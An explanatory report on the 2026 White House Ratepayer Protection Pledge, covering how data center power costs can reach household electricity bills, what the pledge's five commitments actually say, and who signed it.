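# The White House pledge to keep AI power demand off household electricity bills (July 2026)

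## How the cost of serving a data center reaches a household bill

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary White House text on who pays for the electricity artificial intelligence needs. A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electricity bill. Seven technology companies signed the pledge in March 2026, and on 23 July 2026 the White House extended it to utilities, electric cooperatives, data center developers and 23 governors. The signers say that data centers, rather than households, will pay for the power and the grid equipment. Whether that promise can be kept depends on how a utility's costs reach household bills.

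A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers and the equipment that cools them. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The report built its estimate up from shipments of servers and chips. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026), from the power industry's research institute, started instead from the data centers running, under construction or announced in each state. It estimated similar shares of 4% to 5% today and 9% to 17% in 2030.

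The present share is therefore fairly certain. The forecasts are much less so. In the Berkeley model, the 2030 figure rises by more than 20% if the servers answering users' requests run harder and use more power when idle. In the central forecast, data centers would account for only about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. But they are concentrated in certain areas, so their added demand may be large for one utility and almost nothing for its neighbor.

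### What a household pays for

Households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in August 2026, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Commercial customers, the group that includes most data centers, paid 14.47 cents, and industrial customers paid 9.64 cents. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the household price will average 18.2 cents in 2026, up from 17.2 cents in 2025, and 18.7 cents in 2027.

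A household's electricity bill is the price per kWh multiplied by the number of kWh used. EIA estimates that the average household bill was $144 a month in 2024. Joint Economic Committee – Minority's *State-by-State Data* (2025), by Democratic congressional staff, projected a rise of about $100 over the whole of 2025. Bills are higher in summer, and the May edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast an average of $197 a month for June to August 2026, up from $185 a year earlier. It forecast that New England households would pay 29.16 cents per kWh and $211 a month, while households in Texas and the states around it would pay 14.86 cents per kWh but $225 a month, because they use about twice as much electricity.

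A household electricity bill pays mainly for generation (power plants and their fuel), transmission (the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances) and distribution (local poles, wires and transformers). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, gives an average split of 58% generation, 13% transmission and 29% distribution, or roughly $84, $19 and $42 of a $144 bill.

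Actual bills differ widely from the average. *Electricity Prices in New Jersey* and *Electricity Prices in New York*, both from the Washington think tank Third Way, break down the bills of two large utilities. Their data come from a joint project of Heatmap News and MIT, which takes rates from state records and utilities' rate books, according to Heatmap News' *Data Collection and Estimation Methodology*.

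| | Generation | Transmission | Distribution | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average split of costs (American Public Power Association) | 58% | 13% | 29% | – |
| PSE&G customer, New Jersey (Third Way) | 49% | 24% | 22% | 5% |
| National Grid customer, New York (Third Way) | 43% | 8% | 13% | 36% |

"Other" usually means taxes, fees and surcharges for state programs. A large data center typically connects at high voltage, so it mostly affects the generation and transmission columns and has much less effect on the cost of neighborhood wires.

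Household bills were rising for reasons that have little to do with AI. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists volatile natural gas prices, higher spending on the grid, inflation, storm repairs and wildfire prevention, in a mix that varies by region and utility. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group (2026) found that shareholder-owned utilities' spending on distribution and transmission rose faster than inflation between 2019 and 2024, partly because equipment was aging, while their generation costs fell in real terms. A higher bill alone is therefore not evidence that a data center caused the increase. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reported for NPR that it is still hard to work out what households pay for data centers and what they gain from them.

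### How a utility sets its total and divides it

For most of the industry's history, as EIA's *Competitive Electricity Prices* (1998) explained, regulators set electricity prices administratively, from the average cost of producing and delivering power. Some states have since opened the generation part to competition. Delivery still works the old way almost everywhere. The calculation starts from the revenue requirement, which is the total that a utility may collect in a year:

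Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Operating costs include fuel, wages, repairs and power bought from others. Depreciation is the share of each asset's original price that customers pay back in a given year. The allowed return is a percentage of the capital that customers have not yet paid back, and it covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The regulator, usually a state commission, approves the percentage. Cooperatives and publicly owned utilities have no outside shareholders, but they still have to make payments on their debt.

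Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation to connect a large customer to the high-voltage grid, and recovers the cost over 40 years with an allowed return of 7%. In the first year, customers owe $2.5 million in depreciation and $7 million in return, before taxes and upkeep. The return shrinks as they pay down the capital. Over the 40 years, they pay the original $100 million plus about $144 million in return. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Energy Affordability* notes that utilities generally recover such investments over decades. Customers will therefore still be paying in the 2050s for what utilities decide to build in 2026.

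The utility then divides the revenue requirement among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It usually divides each cost according to what causes it. Fuel use depends on the number of kWh sold, so each class pays for fuel in proportion to its consumption. Plants and transmission lines have to be large enough for the busiest hours of the year, so each class pays for much of their cost according to its demand in those hours. The cost of meters and billing depends on the number of customers.

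How to divide a power plant's cost among customers is open to argument, because the plant both meets peak demand and produces energy all year. If households use 40% of a utility's electricity but account for 50% of demand in the peak hour, their share of a plant's $100 million annual cost is $40 million when divided by consumption and $50 million when divided by peak demand. Data centers run through the night, so their share of total consumption tends to be larger than their share of the peak. Dividing costs by peak demand instead of consumption therefore tends to shift costs from data centers to households.

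Households also pay more per kWh than industry partly because distributing power to many small customers costs more, as EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices* notes, while industrial customers buy in bulk and can take power at higher voltages. The gap between the two prices therefore does not prove a cost shift, meaning a cost that one group causes and another pays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group list both the cost of service and economic development aims among the possible reasons that household rates have risen faster than business rates. In the year to August 2026, however, the average industrial price rose 7.3% and the household price 3.4%, according to EIA. Weather may explain part of that difference, because EIA calculates price as revenue divided by sales, and in a hot month a household's fixed charges are spread over more kWh.

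### Routes to a higher bill, and one to a lower bill

The most obvious way the cost reaches household bills is through new power plants. When demand outgrows the existing plants, the utility builds or contracts for more, and the cost enters the revenue requirement. A new plant usually costs more than an old one that customers have largely paid off. Under average-cost pricing, all customers share the difference unless the utility charges the new customer separately.

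The cost of new lines reaches household bills in a similar way, but it is harder to divide among customers. A substation at the data center's fence serves only the data center, so the utility can bill it for the work. A network upgrade is work on the shared transmission grid that the new customer makes necessary but others also use, and no meter records each customer's share. Utilities also often build for several purposes at once. Facilities Dive (2026), reporting on EIA's May outlook, quoted the agency as saying that East Coast utilities attribute their rate increases to fuel and to transmission spending, both to withstand extreme weather and to accommodate rising demand.

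A stranded cost is the unpaid cost of equipment built for a customer who leaves or uses less than planned. Ten years into its life, the $100 million substation above still has $75 million left to pay off. If the data center closes and no contract covers the balance, the utility will ask its remaining customers to pay it. The substation is built to last much longer than the AI servers it powers, which Smith and colleagues assume last five years on average. Owners can refit a building with new servers, but they may choose not to. Forecasts of demand for AI chips also change quickly. They found that recent projections of shipments in 2030 were as much as half below earlier ones, although the newer chips are more powerful and each draws more electricity.

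Wholesale market prices are the least visible way that data center demand raises household bills. Many utilities own few or no power plants and buy power in regional wholesale markets. As demand rises, grid operators call on more expensive plants, and the price goes up for every buyer. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) attributes recent rate increases in New England and New York to higher wholesale prices, which reach customers there more readily because the utilities do not own generation. Some regions also hold auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year, and expected data center demand can raise auction prices before the data centers start operating.

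A new data center can also lower household bills. Many of a utility's costs, especially for existing lines and plants, stay the same whether it sells a little more electricity or a little less. When a new customer contributes to those fixed costs, other customers have less to cover. The effect is easiest to see in reverse. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reported in March 2026 slides that shrinking sales had made price increases worse. The benefit is greatest where the grid has spare capacity. Where the utility has to build to serve the new customer, other customers' bills fall only if the extra sales bring in more than the added cost.

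### A worked example

These numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible. A utility collects $3.0 billion a year on sales of 25 million megawatt-hours (MWh, each 1,000 kWh), an average of 12 cents per kWh. A new data center has a maximum demand of 500 megawatts (MW) and uses 80% of that on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it adds about 3.5 million MWh to the utility's sales.

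If serving the data center costs $300 million a year, the utility collects $3.3 billion on 28.5 million MWh, and the average price falls to about 11.6 cents per kWh. If serving it costs $600 million, the average rises to about 12.6 cents. The average stays the same if the cost is about $420 million, which is the old average price times the amount of electricity sold to the data center.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the data center uses 80% of its capacity on average. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers currently use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, because owners want spare capacity for failures and maintenance. They add that this figure is poorly documented. If the 500 MW is a reservation and average use is 250 MW, the data center adds only 2.2 million MWh and the break-even point drops to about $263 million. A cost of $300 million would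 then raise the average slightly, to 12.1 cents. Lower use would save some fuel, but lines and plants sized for 500 MW would cost the same.

Even a correct average does not determine what households pay. In the 80% case, suppose that before the data center arrived, households bought 10 million MWh at 15 cents per kWh and all other customers bought 15 million MWh at 10 cents, so each group paid $1.5 billion. Suppose also that the two groups share equally any surplus or shortfall the data center leaves. A household using 900 kWh a month, close to the US average, starts with a monthly bill of $135.

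| Yearly cost of serving the data center | What its owner pays | Average price, all customers | Household price | Change in monthly household bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $350 million (10 cents per kWh) | 11.6 cents | 14.7 cents | −$2.27 |
| $300 million | $245 million (7 cents per kWh) | 11.6 cents | 15.3 cents | +$2.46 |
| $600 million | $600 million (17.1 cents per kWh) | 12.6 cents | 15.0 cents | none |
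| $600 million | $350 million (10 cents per kWh) | 12.6 cents | 16.2 cents | +$11.23 |

A utility can truthfully report that a data center lowered its average price while its household customers are paying more. If serving the data center costs $300 million, the average price falls to 11.6 cents whatever the owner pays, but household bills fall if the owner pays 10 cents and rise if it pays 7. Seven cents is low but not absurd, since industrial customers nationwide paid an average of 8.62 cents in 2025, according to the EIA. If serving the data center costs $600 million, the average price rises, but households pay nothing extra as long as the owner covers the full cost.

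The table also leaves out market prices. Suppose the utility buys 10 million MWh a year on the wholesale market for its existing customers, and the data center's demand raises the market price by $5 per MWh. The utility then pays another $50 million a year. If households bear half of that, their monthly bill rises by $2.25, which almost exactly cancels the saving in the table's best case, even though the data center's owner has paid more than the full cost of its own service.

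## What the pledge says and how it came about

A data center can raise household bills even when its owner pays the full cost of service, so the exact wording of the pledge matters. President Donald Trump first described it in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. He told Congress that major technology companies had "the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and could build their own power plants, the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY reported in *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*. He did not name the companies, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Plumer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *As Electric Bills Rise, Trump Says Tech Companies Should Pay More* that the announcement gave few details and that experts thought such promises would be hard to verify or enforce.

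Seven companies signed the pledge at the White House eight days later, on 4 March. By then the obligation had become a voluntary commitment, and building a power plant was one of several options. The White House transcript, *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), shows that the companies' representatives signed copies of the pledge, while Trump signed a proclamation announcing it.

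The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), is more strongly worded than the pledge the companies signed. In it, Trump declared that the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs," but the word "guarantee" does not appear in the pledge. His declaration is in the proclamation's introduction, which is followed by only two numbered clauses. In one, Trump proclaimed that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States." In the other, he recorded that seven companies had accepted the pledge's terms. Neither clause instructs an agency to do anything.

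On 13 July, Renshaw and Kearney (2026) reported in the Reuters article *White House to Rally Utilities, Data Centers for AI Power Cost Pledge* that the White House planned to bring in utilities and data center developers. They cited three people familiar with the plans, who also expected governors to take part. Two days later, Plautz, Colman and colleagues (2026) reported in *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* that the governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri had already signed. The article described the pledge as covering data centers' water use as well as their energy, but the published text does not mention water.

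Trump announced the expansion on 23 July at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) headquarters. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it was meant to ensure that "everyone involved in building and powering data centres pays their own ..." (IANS, 2026, *Trump Expands AI Power Pledge to Shield Consumers from Rising Costs*).

### The five commitments

The expansion added signers but did not change the substance of the five commitments. Their wording is the same in the March and July versions of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, apart from trivial edits.

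The five commitments follow a general promise by the companies to protect consumers from price hikes "due to data center energy and infrastructure requirements" and to lower electricity costs "in the long term." The words "including by" introduce the commitments, so the general promise is broader than the list. A company whose demand raised wholesale prices for every buyer would arguably be breaking the general promise, but none of the five commitments would require it to compensate the other buyers.

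Companies pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need to meet their "new energy demands," and to pay its full cost. The pledge therefore seems not to cover existing data centers, except for any expansions. The power must come from "new or otherwise additive power plants." The pledge does not define "additive," which presumably means a plant that increases the total supply. The law firm Perkins Coie treats this as a real requirement and expects signers to pursue their own power plants and long-term contracts to buy other plants' output. Companies will also add capacity for the public, but only "where possible."

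Under the pledge, companies will pay for every new upgrade to power lines and substations "required to service their data centers," including "adequate network upgrade costs." Network upgrades are the shared works whose cost is hardest to divide, and the word "adequate" could allow a company to pay part of that cost and consider its promise kept. "Required" is also open to dispute, because utilities often build one line for several purposes.

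Companies also promise to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates for the power and equipment that utilities bring online for them, "whether they use the electricity or not." How much this protects households from stranded costs depends on the rate and on how many years the company must pay it, and the pledge sets neither. The administration and Mid-Atlantic governors had already included a similar principle in a January 2026 agreement on PJM, the region's power market. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, found that the pledge largely resembles the large-load tariffs (special prices and contract terms for very large customers) that 25 utilities had already adopted or proposed.

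The commitment on local jobs has little to do with electricity bills. Companies pledge to invest in the communities where they build, including by "hiring from within the local community" and setting up training programs. In the White House fact sheet for the March signing, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), officials predicted "thousands of jobs." The pledge itself doesn't give a number of jobs, set a minimum share for local people or define "local." It also doesn't distinguish between construction work and permanent jobs, and the difference can be large. *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026), from the Edison Electric Institute, the association of shareholder-owned utilities, gives the example of an Amazon project in Richmond County, North Carolina, with 2,000 temporary jobs and 500 permanent ones.

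At the July event, speakers talked more about local revenue than about hiring. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, described an agreement with Meta that had raised enough money to give teachers in one parish five-figure bonuses, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. That kind of money can matter a good deal to a community, and it may leave a household better off overall if its property tax falls. But the pledge contains no promise about taxes, and a lower tax bill doesn't show that electricity customers avoided a cost.

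Under the last commitment, companies will work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable and, "whenever possible," make their backup generators available when power is scarce. Data centers keep these generators for outages. Data centers can also help during shortages by using less power. Google's president, Ruth Porat, said at the March signing that Google moves computing work elsewhere during extreme weather. The pledge does not mention this, although a company could count it as a contribution to reliability.

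Officials often left out the pledge's qualifiers when they described it. The table also draws on the White House's web page for the pledge, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, and on Senate Democrats' transcript of Trump's July speech, *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026).

| Subject | Official description | Wording of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
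| Source of power | Trump in March, in the White House transcript: "They're not going to be taking from the grid" | Companies may "build, bring, or buy" power |
| Surplus power | Trump in July, in the Senate Democrats transcript: "a lot of electricity left over" | Extra capacity "where possible" |
| Shared grid works | White House pledge page: "including network upgrade costs" | "including adequate network upgrade costs" |
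| Backup generators | White House fact sheet: companies will coordinate "to make backup generation resources available" | "whenever possible" |
| Household bills | Proclamation in the Federal Register: companies "guarantee" no increase | Companies "agree to protect" consumers from price hikes |
| When costs will fall | Trump in March, in the White House transcript: "a little while, but not long" | "in the long term" |

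### What governors and utilities promised in July

All five commitments describe what data center companies will do, and the White House lists them under the heading "Five commitments companies make when they sign." Governors do not build or buy power for data centers. Utilities may, but they normally pass the cost on to customers, and the question is which customers pay. The new signers therefore needed a different kind of promise.

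The governors' promise is a one-sentence addendum to the July text. In it, they agree to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." They share the companies' aim of protecting consumers from price hikes, but they pursue it "while developing the infrastructure needed" for America's economic and technological leadership. The addendum contains no specific action, such as supporting a bill or asking a state commission to open a case, so a governor who did very little could still argue that this was the greatest extent possible.

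It is less clear what utilities and developers signed. The published July document has signature blocks only for the 23 governors. As of 23 November 2026, the White House's pledge page listed utilities, cooperatives and developers as "backing the pledge," but gave no separate text for them. They may have signed the same addendum, since its phrase "in our respective positions" could also apply to them. The July announcements from the Edison Electric Institute and the American Public Power Association contain no separate utility text either. The Association referred readers to the March fact sheet for the specific actions, which are those of the technology companies.

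Signers gave differing accounts of what they had agreed to:

- The Office of the Governor of Idaho's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026) has the strongest version: participants commit to ensuring that the cost of powering new data centers does not fall on existing customers.
- Tri-County Electric Cooperative in Oklahoma said that participants "pledge to support policies and practices that protect ratepayers," as Pierce reported in a local newspaper.
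- The Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) presents the commitments as those of developers and technology companies, although the association was itself a signer.
- The American Public Power Association said that other customers "should not bear the brunt" of the costs, which would allow them to bear some.

The first promise would be broken if a data center raised electricity bills in Idaho, but a cooperative could keep the second by supporting legislation that failed to pass.

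EPA (2026) described the expansion in much stronger terms, announcing that the pledge "extends those obligations across the full chain of parties," meaning utilities, developers and states as well as technology companies. The published wording does not support this claim. The governors agreed to implement principles as far as their positions allow, and no public document shows a utility accepting an obligation to pay for anything.

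In statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), several utilities said they were already doing what they had pledged. Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking." PPL, which owns utilities in several states, pointed to tariffs that regulators had already approved and could enforce. Signing probably changes little for companies like these, because any protection their customers have comes from the tariffs.

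The pledge is less clear for developers, because they lease their buildings to other companies. The commitments refer to "their data centers," which could mean the landlord's or the tenant's. If a tenant leaves early, each could say the other had promised to keep paying for the power.

### What the text leaves out

The pledge sets no baseline for measuring a price increase. Suppose a household pays $144 a month before a data center opens and $160 three years later. If the bill would have reached $165 without the data center, the data center has saved the household $5 a month. If it would have reached $155, the data center has cost the household $5 a month. The household sees a $16 increase either way. To check whether the company kept its promise, someone has to estimate what the bill would have been without the data center, but the pledge provides no method for this and names nobody to do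 it.

The pledge also does not define a price hike. It refers variously to prices, utility bills and electricity costs, which can change independently. It also alternates between "the ordinary household," "American consumers" and "all ratepayers," so it is unclear how far small businesses can rely on each commitment.

The pledge sets no deadlines. A company could open a data center in 2027 and pay for a new power plant that starts running in 2031. For those four years, the data center would draw on existing supply and might push up prices for everyone else, yet the company could still say it had paid for new power as promised.

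Companies do not have to report anything under the pledge, and they face no penalty for breaking it. Lena Moffitt, who directs the environmental group Evergreen Action, said in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) that the agreement has no enforcement mechanism and that ratepayers cannot verify whether companies keep their word. When utilities and governors joined, she repeated the objection in Evergreen Action's *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), calling it a pledge with "no consequences if they break it." Moffitt is a political opponent of the administration, but her criticism is consistent with the published text. At the March signing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people, but the text contains no procedure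 by which either could hold them to account.

Companies can still keep the pledge even if nobody enforces it, and some may write their commitments into contracts that a court or regulator would uphold. But outsiders cannot tell which companies have done so without seeing those contracts and the underlying cost figures.

### Why the administration chose a pledge

The pledge gives fairness as its reason. It says Americans "should not be footing the bill for the benefit of private companies" and that the growth of data centers should instead make electricity more affordable for everyone.

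Another reason is competition with China. Trump said at the EPA event that the United States was ahead in AI and that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period." According to Renshaw and Kearney, the White House's position is that the country can win only by rapidly expanding power generation and transmission, but that consumers should not have to pay for it.

Trump also argued that the existing grid could never supply what the companies wanted. At the March signing, he said that energy demand would more than triple by 2035, partly because of AI. This is far above mainstream forecasts for electricity. The Berkeley Lab figures imply that total US electricity use will grow by about 35% between 2024 and 2030. More broadly, he argued that companies had their own reasons to agree, since they could not build without new power plants. In return, he promised approvals for power plants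 within two to four weeks, though the pledge does not include that offer.

Scripps News asked why the administration did not seek a law instead. In its report, carried by the Las Vegas television station KTNV, a senior official replied that legislation is "slow moving" and "a very blunt tool," and that it cannot account for what comes next. The official expected "different deals" in different places. Different deals make some sense, because a utility with spare power plants faces a different problem from one that has to build. But the pledge could have allowed for such differences and still included reporting requirements and penalties. States were also moving faster than the official's argument suggests. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, reported for the Associated Press that by July, dozens of state legislatures or utility commissions had moved to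 make data centers pay for their electricity.

The administration also had political reasons and was fairly open about them. Trump said at the March signing that the companies "need some PR help" because the public expected a new data center to make electricity more expensive. The official who spoke to Scripps News similarly said that people opposed data centers because they feared higher electricity prices, and that the pledge responded to that fear.

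The fear was more pressing because electricity prices were already rising and midterm elections were due in November 2026. Newsday reported in March that prices had risen 6.3% over the previous year, and described opposition to rising power prices as a key factor in Democratic victories in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. Nilsen's CNN article, *Trump, tech companies sign voluntary pledge to protect consumers*, described the signing as another attempt to calm voters' worries about the cost of living. Boak and Daly found that by July the March commitment had done little to comfort voters. At the EPA event, Trump told the governors and executives, "you have to convince your community."

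## Who signed and who did not

By 23 November 2026, the pledge had 350 signatories, counting the 327 utilities, cooperatives, data center companies and trade associations listed on the White House's web page and the 23 governors who had signed the July addendum. Only seven had signed in March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The total is hard to interpret because a company with millions of customers counts the same as a cooperative that serves one small town, and some entries overlap.

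### Counting the signers

On 23 July, NOTUS counted 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives, 28 developers and 23 governors, not including the seven technology companies. The total of 212 new signers is consistent with the White House press release for the event. *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) gives a figure of "more than 200 additional" signers, which includes states as well as companies.

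*Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, an Associated Press (AP) article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed the pledge, including 55 utilities and 27 developers. If the other 105 companies were all cooperatives, AP's figures match those from NOTUS almost exactly. MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, reported 29 developers and counted utilities and cooperatives together as "more than 150 electricity sellers."

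Other reports that day put the total at just under 200, probably from a slightly earlier tally. Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, wrote before the event that Trump would announce almost 200 more signers. A White House official told The Center Square, a news service, that there were "nearly 200 additional stakeholders," according to Columbia Gorge News. That figure included the 23 governors.

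Some coverage then misreported the total as a number of companies, including the headline of Moon (2026), *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*. NOTUS counted 189 organizations that joined in July, or 196 with the seven from March. Any report of 200 utilities was further off, since there were 55 utilities, or 161 including cooperatives.

The table leaves out the seven technology companies. The November figures come from the labels on the White House's own list.

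| Date (2026) | Source | Utilities | Cooperatives | Developers | Governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | NOTUS | 55 | 106 | 28 | 23 |
| 23 July | AP in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 55 | 105 (remainder) | 27 | 23 |
| July | MeriTalk | more than 150, including cooperatives | – | 29 | 23 |
| 23 November | White House | 72 | 207 | 41 | 23 |

The White House now claims "more than 300 organizations." Compared with the NOTUS figures, its list has grown by 131 entries since July, and 101 of those are cooperatives. The list has no signing dates, and officials may have sorted some organizations differently in July, so the list alone does not show which signers came later.

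### What the list counts as one signer

American Electric Power, which owns utilities in 11 states, has eight entries on the list, one under its own name and seven for subsidiaries: AEP Ohio, AEP Texas, Appalachian Power, Indiana Michigan Power, Kentucky Power, Public Service Company of Oklahoma and Southwestern Electric Power Company. Exelon owns several utilities, including those serving Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, but has only one entry. Southern Company has two, one for the parent and one that combines Georgia Power, Mississippi Power and Alabama Power.

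Ten entries on the list are trade associations, including the American Public Power Association, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and statewide groups in Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oklahoma. An association can lobby for the pledge's principles and advise its members, but it does not set their rates. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents shareholder-owned utilities, praised the expansion but is not on the list.

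The list also has some clerical problems. Central Electric Cooperative appears twice with the same web address, and the list labels three Nebraska public power districts as cooperatives, although they are publicly owned. Two cooperatives called Southeastern Electric have different addresses and seem to be separate organizations.

About 300 organizations remain after removing the subsidiaries whose parents are also listed, the ten associations and the one clear duplicate, so the White House's total is only slightly inflated. But even the shorter list counts some customers twice, because many local cooperatives buy their power from a larger cooperative that they jointly own. In Kentucky, for example, Big Rivers Electric Corporation supplies three local cooperatives. *Kentucky utilities sign Trump's data center pledge* (2026), by the public radio station WEKU, reports a spokeswoman as saying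 that all four had signed, which means the households served by the three local cooperatives are counted twice.

The signers also vary widely in size. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, serves 10 million people in seven states. Cordova Electric Cooperative serves a fishing town in Alaska. ITC Holdings owns transmission lines and has no household customers. If a developer wants to build a data center in a cooperative's territory, the pledge may matter a great deal to the cooperative's members, because one large data center can use more power than all of its existing customers combined. But many of the smaller cooperatives may never have a project that the pledge applies to.

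### The claims of 80% and 263 million people

In its July release, the White House said that the pledge covered 80% of all power delivered to US homes and businesses and protected 263 million Americans "when a data center is built nearby." Officials did not explain either figure in the release or on the web page.

They most likely added up the electricity delivered by the utilities that signed and, separately, the number of people living in their service areas. The two figures are consistent with this, since 263 million is about 77% of the US population. The governors' signatures alone cannot account for the 263 million figure, because their 23 states have only about 120 million residents.

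The total depends heavily on how officials treated the trade associations. The American Public Power Association said it had signed "on behalf of public power." If officials therefore counted every publicly owned utility, the total would include the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which is not on the list under its own name. A count of only the utilities that signed for themselves would be a stronger basis for the claim.

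Both figures were the same in November as in July, although the list had grown by 131 entries. Perhaps officials did not recalculate them. The new signatories may also have been too small to change a rounded percentage, or the July count may already have included their customers through an association or a wholesale supplier.

Even if the figures are correct, they count the people whose utility signed, which is different from how many are protected. In much of Texas, for example, Oncor delivers electricity to households but other companies sell it to them, so Oncor's signature has little effect on the generation part of the bill. A utility's signature also cannot protect its customers when a distant data center raises prices across a regional market. States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) reported that, according to Trump, the initiative would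 "supply" 80% of the country's power. That claim goes further than the White House release, and the pledge itself does not supply any power.

A more useful figure would be the share of planned data center demand that belongs to companies that signed, because only they promised to pay. The White House does not give this figure on its page or in its release.

### What utilities said, and which are missing

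Most of the country's largest shareholder-owned utilities signed, including Duke Energy, Southern Company, NextEra Energy, Dominion Energy, Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric. Few of them announced anything new. PPL and Indiana Michigan Power presented the pledge as something they already did, and others made similar statements in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the White House's collection of reactions to the July event. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, was confident that "the approach we are taking" would bring lasting benefits. Oklahoma Gas & Electric said it was reaffirming a commitment from its proposed large-load tariff. Customers might not yet have that protection, because the tariff needs regulators' approval to take effect.

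These statements are plausible, because some of the same companies had started work on such tariffs earlier. Latitude Media found that subsidiaries of American Electric Power, NextEra, Duke and Southern were among the 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed them. It also found that every data center deal the White House credited with saving customers money predated the pledge.

Big Rivers made one of the clearest promises. Its spokeswoman told WEKU that the cooperative and its members "will not bear any associated generation or transmission costs." Outsiders could later check that promise against the cooperative's contracts and rates. The Tennessee Valley Authority said that signing strengthened its commitment to keep energy affordable, which would be much harder to check.

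Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the new signers could make "a meaningful difference" at the institutions with authority to enforce the pledge's principles. But he pointed out that utilities disagree about whether their customers should be able to buy their own power on the market. If a utility doesn't allow this, a data center in its area may be unable to "bring" its own supply as the pledge envisages. None of the utilities in the White House's collection of statements said it would change its position on this.

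Several large utilities were missing from the list in November, including Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City; Eversource, which serves much of New England; and the Los Angeles utility. National Grid appears only as National Grid Ventures, which is separate from the group's regulated utilities in New York and Massachusetts. The list also lacks Constellation and Vistra, two of the largest owners of power plants that sell into competitive markets.

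The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative may be the most relevant utility that did not sign. Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, according to States Newsroom. Dominion, the main utility there, and the neighboring Rappahannock Electric Cooperative both signed.

The White House has not published a list of the organizations it invited, so a utility that did not sign may not have been asked to. It may also have stricter rules for data centers than a utility that did sign.

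### Why the developers' signatures matter

The technology companies that signed in March rent many of their buildings from developers. The developer often finds the site, applies for the grid connection and signs the power contract, sometimes before it has a tenant. The tenant then pays for electricity through its lease, but the developer is the utility's customer, and the utility will seek payment from the developer if the tenant leaves. A pledge signed only by technology companies would not have covered these contracts.

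The 41 companies that the White House lists as data center businesses, besides the original seven, do quite different things:

- Equinix and Digital Realty own data centers around the world and lease space in them. Equinix is best known for buildings that many customers share, so one power contract can serve hundreds of tenants.
- QTS builds large campuses, often for a single technology company. The White House cited its arrangement with Alliant Energy in Wisconsin, where it said developers would cover all the energy and infrastructure costs of their facilities.
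- CoreWeave rents out computing power on AI chips. It has leased many of its data centers from other companies, so it can be a developer's tenant and a supplier to an AI company at the same time.
- Crusoe builds data centers for AI and sometimes the power plants to run them. The White House said that its new 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, would run entirely on its own gas generation and batteries.

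The rest of the group includes Prologis, which mainly owns warehouses, and three companies that have mined cryptocurrency: Bitdeer, CleanSpark and Core Scientific. Such companies control land and grid connections that AI companies want.

Responsibility can be hard to trace when several companies share a project. At an earlier campus in Abilene, Crusoe built the data centers, Oracle leased them, and OpenAI used the computing power. All three have signed the pledge, but only their contracts determine which of them would owe the utility money if the project failed. A developer may also set up a separate company for each project, and signing the pledge does not by itself make the developer liable for that company's bills.

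Apple, which runs its own data centers, was not on the list in November, nor were the AI company Anthropic and the developer TeraWulf. TeraWulf has proposed two projects in Kentucky that would together use 1,500 MW. WEKU reported that this is as much as the region's largest power plants generate. If TeraWulf builds them without signing, nearby households will have to rely on their utility and the state commission, which can reject the contracts, to keep the added costs off their bills.

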